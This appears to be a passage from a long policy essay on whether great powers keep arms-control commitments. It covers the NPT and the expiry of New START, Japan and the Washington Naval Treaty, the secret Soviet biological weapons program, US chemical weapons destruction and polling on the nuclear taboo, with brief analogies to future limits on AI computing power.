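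Enforcement was also uneven. The United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, and when that failed, it pressed them to keep the weapons hidden and untested. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, said the United States still objected to the Pakistani program but would "set that aside for the time being."

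Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's, but the treaty deserves less credit for it if Coe and Vaynman are right. A signature may restrain a government largely because a superpower is ready to punish it for violating the treaty. The superpowers would then have fulfilled the great-power duty that suited them, policing other states, but they did much less about their duty to disarm.

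### Does failure to disarm drive others to the bomb?

Diplomats from non-nuclear states often warn that the treaty cannot survive if the five nuclear-weapon states never disarm. Scheinman (2021) says this dispute has split the parties into two rigid camps, one that sees slow disarmament as bad faith and one that blames it on relations among the major powers.

*Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012) sorts the arguments for and against a link between the two by the kind of cause they rely on: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics or psychology. One security argument is that large arsenals frighten other countries into wanting their own, while one argument about norms is that a rule loses authority when its sponsors ignore their own obligations under it. Because the paper compares arguments and what would test them, it gives no estimate like Fuhrmann and Lupu's.

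Skeptics answer that countries build bombs because of dangerous neighbors or ambitious leaders, and that the deep cuts to American and Russian arsenals after the Cold War produced no noticeable increase in support for nonproliferation. Some expect that American disarmament would instead encourage proliferation, because allies that rely on American protection, such as Japan and South Korea, might decide they needed their own nuclear weapons.

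Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament tend, on balance, to increase support for nonproliferation, but that so much else affects governments that disarmament alone would not make the treaty effective. A state that resents the five can help them less without building a bomb. Brazil declared in its 2008 defense strategy that it would not accept stricter inspections until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it still has not accepted them. The theory of special responsibilities predicts this reaction. The five have lost some of the cooperation they want, but they have not had to give up any weapons as a result.

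### The limits expire and the review fails

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Russia stopped participating in inspections after invading Ukraine. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for another year. President Trump made no formal reply, called the treaty badly negotiated and let it lapse on February 5, 2026. He wanted a better deal that included China. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* explains that China refuses to negotiate because the other two have around 4,000 warheads each, several times its own total.

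China is in effect turning the argument about special responsibilities on its fellow nuclear powers by saying that those with the most weapons should disarm first. That argument becomes less persuasive every year as China's own arsenal grows, and the Pentagon expects it to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. American officials also accuse China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis," according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*.

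Article VI obliges the United States and Russia to negotiate, but for the first time in decades no treaty limits their nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest, and nobody is negotiating one. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source as saying that no dialogue was under way.

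The parties to the NPT met in New York in spring 2026 to review the treaty and failed to agree for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was paragraph 15 of an eight-page draft, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping the paragraph. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer included a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. On May 22 the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced he would not put the text forward. He said that no single state had blocked it and that delegates also disagreed about other sections.

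Iran had already made the promise in paragraph 15 when it accepted Article II, as had every other non-nuclear party. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, which might have justified singling it out, but the final draft no longer included the passages about that breach and about North Korea's weapons. Geo News reports that it also no longer included a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. The draft was hard to defend as even-handed because it named Iran but not the two largest nuclear powers.

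*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) places the failure in a familiar pattern, in which a single regional quarrel prevents agreement on the whole document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers' resistance to discussing disarmament seriously, and argues that this failure was different because the divisions involved all five. The cuts to the draft support Chatham House's view, since the document would have committed the nuclear powers to very little even if Iran and the United States had settled their quarrel.

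The treaty has survived three failed reviews. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues 2026), Ankit Panda calls it "not broken, but bent." He says its members still treat it as essential, but he doubts that this can continue indefinitely if the United States, Russia and China keep drifting apart.

*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. All five recognized nuclear powers had endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

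## The fixed ratios of the Washington Naval Treaty

Unlike the NPT, which bars its lower tier from having nuclear weapons, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited every party, including the two strongest. But it also ranked them by assigning each a fixed tonnage of battleships. Battleships were not considered shameful, so stigma played little part. The treaty is instead a test of whether a rising great power will accept a fixed lower rank in return for limits on its rivals. Japan did so for more than a decade before leaving the treaty.

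### The terms of 1922

On November 12, 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with a startling offer. He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and scrap 66 that they had built or begun, 30 of them American. In the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), signed the following February, these three countries, France and Italy abandoned their building programs. They also accepted ceilings on the capital ships they could later build as replacements:

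| Country | Ceiling (tons) | Share of the American ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

The ratio among the three largest navies was 5:5:3. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a set of slides for wargamers, puts the five powers' scrapping at more than 1.6 million tons, about three times the American limit.

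Once the powers had agreed on a ratio, any exception for one of them affected the others. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes wanted scrapped. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, reports that under the resulting compromise the Americans completed two more ships, Britain got permission to build two new ones, and all three countries scrapped more old ships.

Hughes denied that he had picked Japan's rank. In a telegram to the American ambassador in Tokyo, published by the Office of the Historian as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he explained that he had taken each navy's existing strength, counting the finished part of ships under construction. That gave a ratio nearer 10 to 5, and he had offered 10 to 6 "to be very liberal." He wrote that if countries argued from their national needs, they would return to competitive building.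 Like the NPT's cut-off date, his rule turned a lead at one moment into a legal rank. France, which disliked ranking level with Italy, accepted its figure only on the understanding that the ratio would not extend to submarines and other smaller warships.

### Why ten points mattered

Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength since 1907, according to the historian Sadao Asada's chapter in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer 1994). Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50% stronger than the defending fleet, because it would be fighting far from its dockyards while the defender could wait near home.

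If Japan had 60% of American strength, the American fleet would have a margin of 10 to 6, or 1.67 to 1, which is enough to attack. At 70%, the margin would be 10 to 7, or 1.43 to 1, which is not enough. The threshold is 1.5 to 1, which Japan would reach with two-thirds of American strength. Two-thirds of the American limit of 525,000 tons is 350,000 tons, 35,000 more than Japan was allowed. The treaty limited each battleship to 35,000 tons, so one more ship of the largest permitted size would have brought Japan to the threshold.

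The gap looks bigger under a rule that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. He argued that a force's fighting power grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. By that rule, the American advantage is about 2.8 to 1 when Japan has 60% and about 2 to 1 when it has 70%.

This reasoning was more precise than naval war ever is, but American planners reasoned the same way. In 1920 Japan obtained a confidential American war plan, and from this and other intelligence its naval staff inferred that the United States also thought it needed a three-to-two advantage. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in Japan's delegation, said that the Americans insisted on 60% and the Japanese on 70% because both had started from the same premises. If the ratio had been high enough to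 make Japan feel safe from attack, American planners would have concluded that they could not defend the Philippines, which the United States then ruled.

The powers got around this by bargaining over bases. In Article XIX, whose text HistoryCentral reproduces, the United States, the British Empire and Japan agreed to keep their fortifications and naval bases in listed territories as they were. For the United States the list included the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii, so an American fleet would have to fight thousands of miles from its nearest well-defended base. Japan accepted similar restrictions on Formosa and several island groups. If the American fleet lost a tenth of its strength on the way, it would arrive with 472,500 tons against Japan's 315,000, a ratio of exactly 1.5 to 1. A ban on new bases would therefore make up for the missing battleship if it added only that much to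 the fleet's losses on the crossing.

### Two admirals and a codebreaker

The head of Japan's delegation, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, thought the bases mattered more than a few points in the ratio. He had admitted to Japan's parliament in 1919 that the country could not keep up with American shipbuilding. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet along with Japan's.

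Kato Kanji, who was not related to him, drew the opposite conclusion from American industrial strength. He argued that the United States needed only a small fleet in peacetime because it could build warships quickly once a war began, while Japan needed a large one from the start. He also held that a sovereign country was entitled to equality, so 70% was already a concession. The navy minister overruled him. Kato Kanji wept and shouted that "war with America starts now" on the day Japan accepted 60%.

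The Americans knew how much Japan would concede because a small codebreaking office in New York, run by Herbert Yardley, was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. In one dated November 28, Tokyo told its delegates to fall back to 65% if they had to, and to 60% as a last resort if the powers froze their Pacific bases. Hughes held out for 60%, and Japan accepted it in December. But Asada finds that Kato Tomosaburo had decided on hearing Hughes's opening speech that Japan had to accept. So the codebreaking probably lowered Japan's ratio by five points at most, and the powers would likely have reached a treaty without it. When Yardley published the story in 1931, his book sold well in Japan and gave the treaty's opponents new reason to feel cheated.

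### The quarrel of 1930 and Japan's exit

Kato Tomosaburo, who had become prime minister, died in August 1923, a week after the treaty came into force. Earlier that year Japan had adopted a defense policy that reflected Kato Kanji's views. It named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy and called a clash inevitable. The treaty hurt naval careers. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. Officers tried to make up for the ratio with harder training. During a night exercise in 1927, two cruisers rammed two destroyers, causing about 120 casualties.

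Even so, a navy committee reported confidentially in 1928 that the treaty was "on the whole advantageous" to Japan because it restricted two much stronger industrial powers. Without the treaty's limits, Japan could build as much as it liked, but so could the United States.

Competition moved to ships that the treaty did not limit in number. Japan planned to use submarines and heavy cruisers to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. In an essay on the naval treaties, Hedley Bull later urged nuclear negotiators to notice that limits on battleships had stimulated work on submarines and aircraft carriers.

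When the powers met in London in 1930 to limit these other ships, Japan had 74% of American strength in them overall and more than 80% in heavy cruisers. Hughes's principle of existing strength would now have favored Japan, but the Americans wanted to extend the 60% ratio instead. Japan asked for 70% overall, 70% in heavy cruisers and 78,000 tons of submarines. In the compromise it got 69.75% overall, 60% in heavy cruisers, and equality in submarines at only 52,700 tons. The United States also promised not to complete three of its heavy cruisers before 1936, so Japan would have slightly more than 70% in that class until then. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, on the website NavWeaps, also barred the parties from laying down replacement battleships through 1936.

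The offer left Japan only a quarter of a percentage point short of its overall target, but Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, compared it to a pie crust without the filling. His war plan depended on submarines and heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the treaty over Kato's objections, and opponents accused the government of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi that November, and he died of the wound the next year. Osumi Mineo, navy minister from 1933, then forced out senior officers who had supported the treaties.

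Japan now demanded equality. On December 29, 1934, it gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second conference in London. The Washington and London limits expired at the end of 1936.

Japan's exit from the treaty turned out much as the committee of 1928 might have predicted. Japan began building two battleships almost twice the old size limit, but in 1940 the US Congress authorized a 70% expansion of the American fleet. Japanese planners had wanted a 70% ratio for defense. They estimated that their navy, at about 70% of American strength in late 1941, would fall to around 30% by 1944, which became an argument for attacking before the ratio declined.

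### Wounded status

One explanation for Japan's exit is that it objected to the lower rank itself. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan proposed a clause on racial equality for the League of Nations covenant, and President Woodrow Wilson blocked it by requiring unanimity. In 1924 the US Congress barred Japanese immigrants completely. The quotas applied to Europeans would have admitted only about 150 a year, so the practical loss was small. The Association for Asian Studies' *Japanese Exclusion and the American Labor Movement 1900 to 1924* says the issue was largely symbolic for Japan's leaders, who objected more to the racist rhetoric than to the terms of the law.

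The political scientist Steven Ward argues that a rising power turns against the international order when it concludes that others will never grant it the standing it deserves. Such "status immobility" discredits moderates at home and strengthens hardliners. Rohan Mukherjee applies a similar idea to naval limits in *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* (2022). He finds that Japan accepted tighter limits in 1922 to stay in the great-power club, even though the American threat was growing. The 1924 US immigration law then denied Japan the standing it had made that sacrifice to keep, which strengthened the treaty's opponents.

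The timing fits this account poorly. Japan signed the treaty after the insult of 1919 and stayed in for ten years after the insult of 1924. In *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, Oh (2025) argues that concern for status held Japan back in the 1920s, when its leaders agreed that recognition as a civilized great power was worth giving up some warships. That consensus collapsed only with the Depression, which discredited the government's whole program. Oh also recounts that in November 1934 the ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo, who had negotiated the compromise of 1930, told an American diplomat that resentment of the immigration law was the real cause of Japanese hostility to the ratio. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed this as a "smoke screen."

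Kato Kanji's letters give some support to both men. In February 1930 he wrote to an admiral in London that the real issue was no longer naval power but national prestige. In the same letter he asked for more telegrams about "Anglo-American oppression," because they would stir up the public and force the government to stiffen its position. His resentment seems sincere, but he also used it for political ends.

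In the *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues 2019) on Ward's book, Kanti Bajpai objects that security and material interests could explain much of the same behavior. Ward answers that he wants to explain particular breaks with the existing order rather than most of Japan's foreign policy. The main one is Japan's departure from the League of Nations in 1933, after the League rejected its case for intervening in Manchuria. On that reading, a slight can strengthen hardliners years before they win, so the delay after the 1924 law does not refute him, but it does make the law hard to defend as the main cause of Japan's exit from the naval treaty.

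If status was the main cause, a treaty that gave China a fixed fraction of American computing power would be fragile even if the fraction were generous. Insults that had nothing to do with chips, such as a ban on Chinese researchers, could also undermine it. Oh's account gives more reason for hope, because it implies that China might accept a lower limit for a time if the treaty recognized it as one of the two countries setting the terms.

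### Ambition in Asia and politics in Tokyo

Japan's demand for a 70% ratio predated both racial insults and came from a plan for war. Emily Goldman's 1994 book *Sunken Treaties* links the fate of the naval limits to the wider politics of East Asia. The powers at Washington also made agreements on China and replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, so the ratio was part of a broader settlement. Later conferences focused more narrowly on ships. After Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan wanted the freedom of action in China that the settlement denied it, and a navy strong enough to keep the United States from interfering.

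Japan's demand for naval equality in 1934 fits this explanation. Japanese doctrine held that a 70% ratio was enough to defend the country but too little to attack with, so by the navy's own reasoning, equality was more than defense required. It would have given Japan clear superiority near home. Pride could also have produced the demand, but the conquest of Manchuria is hard to explain as a response to an immigration law.

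Ambition does not explain the timing either, because many naval officers had wanted more ships all along. Until the early 1930s, prime ministers and moderate admirals could overrule them. Hardliners took control of policy after the Depression, the shooting of Hamaguchi and Osumi's purge. Resentment over status helped them win, but they already had their war plan.

If strategy mattered most, the United States and China could not keep a computing ratio for long without some understanding about Taiwan and the military use of AI. They would also have to agree on what a given share of computing power can do. The two navies shared a rule of thumb for this, but AI planners have none, and better algorithms can get more out of the same chips. Hughes's rule of basing ratios on existing strength would be a poor starting point, because it would give China about 14% of the American total, by Epoch AI's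 count of the computing power added since 2022. That is far below the 60% that Kato Kanji thought intolerable.

If domestic politics decided the outcome, even a ratio that suited both countries could fail after a change of leaders. Politicians in Washington as well as Beijing could easily campaign against a published number. American naval officers and their allies in Congress also attacked the 1922 treaty, complaining that it had weakened the stronger fleet.

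## Secret Soviet violation of the biological weapons ban

Japan gave two years' notice before it left the naval limits, but the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention without ever announcing that it was leaving. It helped to write the treaty, signed it in April 1972 and then secretly built what was, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, by far the largest program of its kind. This is one of the most direct tests of whether a great power keeps a ban that it sponsors. The United States, by contrast, destroyed its declared chemical weapons in front of international inspectors.

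### A treaty without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons program in November 1969. His officials thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised them, argued that developing germ weapons could weaken the United States. Germs are cheap, so a country that copied American methods could threaten mass death without paying for a nuclear program. The United States would therefore lose little from a ban that kept a cheap weapon from poorer states. Devereaux makes a similar argument about gas.

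Britain then proposed a treaty on germ weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same treaty, but in 1971 it dropped that demand and settled the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two countries left out two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. The Soviet government had long resisted foreign inspectors. The Americans did not insist on them, since they had already given up the weapons and did not expect a cheater to gain much.

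In Article I of the treaty, published as NTI's *BTWC Text*, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Compliance therefore depends on what the germs are for. A vaccine maker and a weapons maker may grow the same germ in the same equipment, and the convention has no inspectors to check the purpose. The Soviet Union could also veto any Security Council action on a complaint.

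The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. A depositary receives other states' ratifications and informs the rest. According to a United Nations legal history, having three depositaries made it easier for states to join when others did not recognize them. East Germany, for example, could sign in Moscow. The convention could not take effect until all three had ratified it, which they did in March 1975. The role did not exempt Moscow from the ban. Russia inherited the role, and a guide from UNODA (2026) still includes instructions for joining states on how to notify the depositary governments.

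### How Biopreparat worked

In December 1971 the UN General Assembly approved the text of the ban by 110 votes to none. At about the same time, Leitenberg says, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons program. Within about two years of signing the treaty, the Soviet government created a new organization, Biopreparat, to do much of the work.

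Biopreparat was officially a civilian enterprise that developed vaccines and medicines. It did make some, which made the cover more convincing, but army generals ran it. According to CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, its real task was to manage a top secret program, code-named Ferment, to create disease agents that had never existed in nature. Genetic engineering was new in the early 1970s, and the program's planners hoped to use it to defeat an enemy's medical defenses.

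Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the Soviet program. The others belonged to the ministries of defense, agriculture and health. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* gives the total workforce as 65,000. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for wartime and could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

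The results were less impressive than the effort. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested thirteen agents and the means to deliver them, but its stocks still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified. Its bombers and munitions could not carry germs to the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been NATO forces, Europe and China.

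### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In the program's worst known accident, at least 66 people died of anthrax in April and May 1979 in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The spores came from Compound 19, an army laboratory that was separate from Biopreparat and had worked on germ weapons since long before Biopreparat existed.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Once reports of a disaster reached the West, American analysts went back to satellite images from that spring. Their findings, described in documents published by the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, included roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. The United States confronted Moscow in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva. Moscow denied the accusation, and Washington never filed a formal complaint with the Security Council.

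The meat story lasted for more than a decade. Meselson found it plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he went to the city with a team that mapped where the victims had been. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the compound, and that livestock had died farther south along the same line. The zone matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, which tainted meat could not explain.

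### Defectors and denials

Western governments knew little about Biopreparat until late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. In March 1990 the United States and Britain jointly asked the Soviet government to end the program. Between May 1990 and July 1991 President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their officials raised the program with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. The military was also lying to him about the program.

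Gorbachev failed to end the germ program, even though he had agreed to deep cuts in nuclear and conventional arms over his generals' objections. Leitenberg points to his political weakness during those months, when the Warsaw Pact was dissolving, Moscow was short of food and Gorbachev was relying on hardliners. The Soviet Union had also openly admitted to having the arms he cut, while ending the germ program publicly would have required him to confess that his country had violated a treaty for fifteen years.

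Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program early in 1992, under American pressure. He had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and in May 1992 he said publicly that the military had caused it. He promised Bush and the British prime minister that he would close the program and dismiss the officers who ran it, but he left them in their posts, and they advised him to continue it. More defectors reported that the work was still going on. Among those who left was Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, who moved to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek.

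In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia signed a statement agreeing to visits to one another's facilities, eventually including Russia's military laboratories. Russian inspectors toured American sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. But Russian negotiators dragged out the talks on the military laboratories until the three countries gave up in 1996. Foreigners gained access to the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites mostly through American and European funding to convert the sites to civilian work, which gave managers a reason to let them in. Three defense ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Since 2021 the US government has said it believes Russia has an offensive program.

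### Why the Soviet leaders cheated

Some Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating too, and American agencies had encouraged them to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and germ weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its program. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

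Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the standard history of the Soviet program in 2012. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their view that the false reports may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Leitenberg seemed to contradict this in testimony two years later, when he concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if Soviet leaders decided to cheat for other reasons and the false reports then led them to expand the anthrax work. The Central Committee papers that scholars have obtained don't mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are poor evidence of what Leonid Brezhnev believed in 1971.

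People inside the program believed that the United States had a secret program too. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and realized that the American weapons program had ended long before. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American program. The belief probably mattered most because managers could use it to justify the work to their staff.

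The Soviet Union also had older motives for its program. It began the program in 1928, when no other country had one. In the early 1970s its main promoters were a few senior scientists, the army directorate in charge of germ weapons and the commission that oversaw military industry. Soviet biology had fallen behind under Stalin, whose government had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Scientists who wanted to catch up could get far more money for weapons than for medicine. Leaders ran little risk in agreeing because there were no inspectors.

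The treaty may also have made cheating more attractive, because a country that keeps a weapon after its rivals give it up has an advantage it lacked when they all had it. A ban on superintelligence would create the same incentive, since a country that kept working while others stopped could take the lead.

### What the taboo changed

The stigma did affect how the Soviet Union ran its program. Officials called germ weapons "Special Problems" even in Politburo papers. They built a civilian organization as a cover, and they could not use the weapons to deter an attack because they could not admit to having them. The secrecy also harmed Soviet citizens. In Sverdlovsk, officials refused to acknowledge an airborne release and instead warned people about contaminated meat.

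In November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying the stocks and keeping everything else, though the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. The leaders were willing to give up finished weapons, which would have been the hardest evidence to explain to an inspector, as long as they kept the ability to make more. This was at most a small concession, and because the work continued, the Soviet case does not meet the test of restraint.

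The Soviet government also used the stigma against others. From 1949 into the 1980s, it accused the United States of waging germ warfare around the world, most famously in Korea. Leitenberg says all these charges were fabricated. In 2022 Russia became the first country to use the convention's complaint procedure, alleging that the United States ran germ weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with it in the Security Council. Here one great power turned the stigma against another while itself suspected of the same offense, although turning a stigma against a great power is supposed to help weak states.

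After the violation was exposed, Russia kept its permanent seat on the Security Council and its role as a depositary of the treaty, and its partners offered it money to convert its laboratories. Iraq spent the 1990s under sanctions that the Security Council tied to its disarmament, including the destruction of its biological weapons. Nobody proposed anything similar for Russia, though the two cases are not equal, because Iraq had also invaded Kuwait and lost a war.

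### The American chemical stockpile

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has the verification rules that the germ weapons treaty lacked. Members have to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, and a member can demand a surprise inspection of another. Great powers have the same duties as everyone else. The United States had wanted to keep 2% of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined, but it dropped this demand in 1991, along with its claim to a right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

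On July 7, 2023, workers at an army depot in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American chemical weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that it was also the last one in the stocks declared by all members. The US Department of Defense called this the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction. The United States had missed the convention's final 2012 deadline, partly because people living near the depots objected to burning the weapons. It reported the delay to the other members and finished before a later deadline of September 30, 2023.

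This is real compliance by a great power, but weaker evidence that stigma restrained one. Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the old stockpile in 1985, when many of the weapons were obsolete or leaking and the army hoped to replace them. The United States gave up the replacements too, after its generals had largely lost interest in gas. It also reserved a privilege for itself through a 1998 law that lets the president refuse a surprise inspection on grounds of national security and bars inspectors from taking chemical samples out of the country.

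Chemical weapons inspectors can count only what a government shows them unless a member of the OPCW demands a surprise inspection, which none has ever done. Philstar's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* (2023) says that some countries may have kept secret reserves. In September 2017, the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tons. Less than six months later, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. A similar poison nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020.

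### How far Americans would go

A government that answers to voters might keep a promise without inspectors if its own public found the weapon unthinkable. Survey experiments suggest that many Americans don't see nuclear weapons that way. *Atomic Aversion*, by Press, Sagan and Valentino, asked people to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. The experiment varied the odds of success but kept civilian deaths the same. When both kinds of missile had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional missiles' chance fell to 45%, about half did.

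*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tested a harder case modeled on 1945. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American ship, and the United States must choose between a ground invasion in which 20,000 of its soldiers would die and bombing an Iranian city to force a surrender. The sample was 780 adults, according to The Journalist's Resource, and respondents read different versions of the bombing. The table combines preferences from The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* with approval figures from Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*.

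| Alternative to the invasion | Preferred the strike | Would approve if the president ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing, 100,000 civilians killed | 67% | about 60% |
| Nuclear strike, 100,000 civilians killed | 55.6% | about 60% |
| Nuclear strike, 2 million civilians killed | 47.7% | 59% |

Only a few hundred people read each version, so the preference figures could be off by about six points. But fewer people chose the nuclear strike than the conventional one that killed the same number, which suggests some aversion to the weapon itself. The last row is more troubling because it implies at least a tenth of respondents would not choose to kill two million civilians but would approve once the president had done it. In another version, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. More than 40% still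 preferred a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 people, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a larger follow-up, found somewhat more restraint. In autumn 2024, researchers gave 2,957 Americans the same Iranian scenario but varied the number of soldiers at risk. About 70% of all choices were for continuing the ground war. Support for a strike that killed 100,000 civilians was 13.8% when the scenario did not mention American deaths and 50% when it predicted 40,000 of them. Support for using a nuclear weapon also depended on the options available. Among people who could at first choose only between the ground war and a bomb that would kill two million, 27.6% chose the bomb. When researchers then added a bomb that would kill 100,000, 40% chose one of the two bombs.

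This sample came from a paid online panel with equal numbers of men and women and nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the difference from 2017 does not prove that the taboo has grown stronger. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also object that such experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Still, the results indicate that a great many voters would accept a president's decision to break the nuclear taboo to save American soldiers. Presidents may still feel bound by the taboo, as Tannenwald argues.

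### When great powers keep their promises

It is tempting to credit the American record to inspection and blame the Soviet one on its absence. A wider comparison makes this harder.

| Country and weapon | International inspection | Demand from inside the state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, germ | None | Low | Ended the program before the treaty |
| Soviet Union, germ | None | High among some officers and scientists | Expanded it in secret |
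| United States, chemical | Yes | Low by the 1990s | Destroyed the declared stocks |
| Russia, chemical | Yes | Low for the stockpile, apparently not for small amounts | Destroyed the declared stocks, but probably kept some agent |

As far as anyone has shown, the United States obeyed the germ weapons ban even without inspections, though some of its secret defensive research came close to violating it. Russia probably broke the chemical weapons ban despite inspections. Neither inspections nor equal terms explain the difference, since all four treaty commitments were equal on paper. Demand for the weapons fits best, because a great power gave up those its armed forces no longer wanted and cheated where an influential group still wanted them.

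Inspection nevertheless greatly reduced how much Russia could keep. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on banned biological weapons work when there were no inspectors, but under inspection Russia destroyed 40,000 tons of chemical weapons and may have kept enough for assassinations. Open politics also helps, because American newspapers, courts and members of Congress could follow the destruction of chemical weapons for decades, while Soviet citizens could not even learn why their neighbors had died. Still, in 2001 the American government rejected a draft agreement to verify compliance with the 1972 biological weapons convention, saying that inspections would expose its defensive research and its companies' secrets without catching cheats.

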